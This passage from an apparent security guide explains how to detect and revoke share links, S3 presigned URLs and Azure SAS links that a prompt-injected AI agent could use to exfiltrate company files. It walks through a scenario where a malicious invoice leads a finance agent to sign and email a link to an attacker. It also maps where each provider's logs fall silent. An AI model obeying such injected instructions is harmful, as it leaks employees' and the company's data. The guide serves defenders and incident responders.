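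Google's logs record less about people outside the company. *Drive log events* explains that these people appear as anonymous unless someone shared the file with them specifically, and that the log never includes their IP addresses. Reads through Google's API appear as "Item content accessed", not as views or downloads, so someone who searches only for downloads would miss the agent's own reads.

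WithSecure found no record in any AWS log of the creation of an S3 presigned URL. The URL's use appears in S3's server access log or in the "data events" of CloudTrail, Amazon's record of account activity, but both are off by default and cost extra. AWS says CloudTrail delivers these events about every five minutes, faster than the server access log.

AWS's *Identifying presigned requests* recommends finding presigned URLs in CloudTrail by looking for requests with the authentication method `QueryString` and an `X-Amz-Expires` field. Each entry shows who signed the link, which file it opened and the IP address the request came from. For the finance agent, an investigator would look for entries with the agent's role as the signer and an IP address outside the company.

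The entry also contains the date in the link. In WithSecure's example, the link was dated 16:14 and someone used it at 16:48, so an investigator could look for the agent's run at 16:14. A hijacked agent can put a false date in the link, so the date is only a clue. WithSecure also warns that a hurried reader of the server access log could wrongly conclude that the download failed. A browser that opens the link may also request the site's icon, and S3 refuses that request, which leaves an "Access Denied" entry in the log.

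Azure makes it easier to match links with approvals, because a broker can put a correlation ID in each user delegation SAS it signs, and Azure copies that ID into the storage log. A download without a known ID is then worth investigating.

### The MITRE entries

MITRE ATT&CK covers share links under "Transfer Data to Cloud Account" (T1537). MITRE's *Cross-Platform Detection of Data Transfer to Cloud Account* (2025) lists log events that should reveal such transfers, including `AnonymousLinkCreated` and `SharingSet` in Microsoft 365 and added permissions in Google Drive. It also mentions detecting the creation of Azure signed links, but the log sources it lists for this are all from AWS, and none of them records the signing of an S3 presigned URL.

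The Microsoft 365 rule also has a setting for the time between reading a file and sharing it outside. An agent can share a folder without opening it, so an alert shouldn't require a read first.

A second technique, "Exfiltration Over Web Service" (T1567), applies when an agent uploads a file to a paste site or public code repository. But detection.fyi's rule *Azure Storage Blob Retrieval via AzCopy* also uses T1567 for downloads through an Azure signed link, so a security team should search for both codes when it checks which alerts it already has. The rule detects the use of AzCopy, Microsoft's copying program, and would miss someone who opened the same link in a browser.

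### Personal accounts and saved copies of links

The company's logs cover only its own accounts. If an agent puts a file in an employee's personal GitHub account, or in an attacker's account like the one PromptArmor used to receive files from Claude Cowork, the company can't see who views it. In Google Drive, the organisation that owns a file logs views by outsiders, so if the agent copies figures into a document in someone's personal Drive, later views of that document won't appear in the company's log.

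During the test, someone should check which personal accounts are logged in on the agent's machine and search those accounts for the marked phrases. Removing the logins is safer than monitoring them. Passive DNS archives can reveal some pages on outside services, but not files in a private account.

The company's own records can leak links too. A chat history contains any link the agent posted. An agent trace, the saved record of the model's inputs and tool calls, also contains links that the agent received but never sent. Developers often need to read traces to fix problems, and anyone who can read a trace can open the linked files while the links still work.

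AWS's *Logging interactions and mitigations* says to treat a presigned URL as a temporary credential and remove its signature before logging it. S3 does this in its own logs, but a company's proxy or agent software may not. Old S3 links in a trace are harmless once they expire, but a SharePoint link with no expiry date may still work years later. The trace should keep the file ID and share ID instead of the link, because the security team needs both to delete the link.

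### Revoking each type of link

Before revoking a link, the company should stop the agent and cut off its access. Otherwise an agent still following the attacker's instructions could create another link.

| Link | How to revoke it | What else stops working |
|---|---|---|
| SharePoint, OneDrive or Google Drive share | Delete the share | Access for everyone who used that link |
| S3 URL from temporary credentials | Revoke the role's sessions | Every program using the role, until it gets new credentials |
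| S3 URL from a permanent key | Deactivate the key | Every program using the key |
| Azure service SAS with a stored policy | Delete the policy | Every link that uses the policy |
| Other Azure service SAS, or account SAS | Rotate the account key that signed it | Every program and link that depends on that key |
| Azure user delegation SAS | Revoke the delegation key | Every link from that key |

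**SharePoint and Google Drive.** In SharePoint, a program can delete a share only on the file or folder that was originally shared. If the agent shared the finance folder, the team has to delete the permission on that folder, not on a spreadsheet inside it. In Google Drive, a clean-up script should change one permission at a time, because Google doesn't support simultaneous permission changes on the same file.

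Deleting a file's shares doesn't cancel a pre-authenticated download link, because the link isn't a share. Removing the user's access to the file may not stop the link immediately either. The team can delete the message that contains the link and test whether moving the file helps, but they may have to wait up to an hour for the link to expire.

**S3.** Nobody can cancel temporary credentials once AWS has issued them. But AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that AWS checks their permissions each time someone uses them, and this includes the use of a presigned URL. "Revoke active sessions" adds a rule to the role that refuses all credentials issued before a certain time. The central condition is:

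```
"DateLessThan": {
  "aws:TokenIssueTime": "the time of revocation"
}
```

The method in AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* blocks a role's sessions if they started before a cut-off time. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds ahead to catch sessions that start while the rule is spreading through its systems. Everyone else using the role also loses access and may lose unsaved work. WithSecure suggests setting the cut-off just after the misused session started, which spares people who logged in later. AWS also lets an administrator block one specific session.

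The rule has no effect on a permanent key, because requests signed with one contain no token issue time.

**Azure.** A stored access policy is a named set of limits that the company keeps on a container and that service SAS links can refer to. Deleting the policy, renaming it or moving its expiry date into the past cancels every link that refers to it. Azure allows only five policies per container, according to Microsoft's *Define a stored access policy*, so a company sharing a container with more than five recipients can't give each one a separate policy.

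Without a policy, the company has to rotate (replace) the account key. Each storage account has two keys, and replacing the wrong one leaves the link working. Microsoft's *Manage storage account access keys* recommends moving programs to the second key before replacing the first, which prevents an outage but leaves the leaked link working during the move. For a link to payroll data, it is probably better to replace the key immediately and accept the outage.

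Revoking the user delegation key disables user delegation links, but rotating the account key doesn't. Azure may take a while to apply the revocation because it caches keys and permissions.

The storage service can refuse further requests for the file, but none of these steps removes a copy that someone has already downloaded. If the file contained passwords or keys, the company also has to replace those.

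### A one-hour link found after 20 minutes

Suppose a malicious invoice makes the finance agent pack the 4 GB folder into one archive in S3 and sign a link to it that is valid for one hour. The agent signs with its machine's temporary credentials. The bucket has no network restriction, but the company has turned on data logging. The attacker's connection runs at 100 megabits per second.

| Time | Event | What the company can see |
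|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent signs the link and emails it to the attacker | The email, but no record of the signing |
| 09:02 | The attacker starts the download | Nothing yet |
| 09:07 | The download finishes | The log entry should arrive within about five minutes |
| 09:20 | An employee finds the email and reports it | The link, the recipient and probably the log entry |
| 09:22 | The security team stops the agent, deletes the archive and revokes the role's sessions | Other programs using the role start to fail |
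| 09:25 | The team tries the link from outside | An error instead of the file |
| 10:00 | The link would have expired | |

The team cut the link's lifetime from 60 minutes to 22, but the attacker needed only five minutes and 20 seconds to download the folder. Nobody noticed for 20 minutes, which was long enough to download 15 GB, almost four times the folder's size. An automatic alert would probably also have come too late, because the log entry might not have arrived until after the download finished.

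Deleting the archive disables this link without affecting anyone else, but the team should first save a list of its contents so the company knows which files were exposed. Revoking the sessions also disables any other links the agent signed with those credentials, and prevents further use of the credentials themselves if the agent leaked them.

If the log shows a completed download, someone has taken the files. If it shows no request, the team should check again later in case an entry is delayed. If data logging was off, the company has to assume that someone took the files, because turning logging on at 09:20 won't recover earlier requests.

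Revocation would have helped more if the attacker had been slower. The team could have stopped the leak completely if the link had been in an image that loads only when a manager opens a message, and no manager had opened the message by 09:22. Revocation would also help with an accidental link that nobody outside the company has found yet. If an attacker is waiting for the link, the company needs a control that makes the link fail on the first attempt, such as the S3 network restriction.
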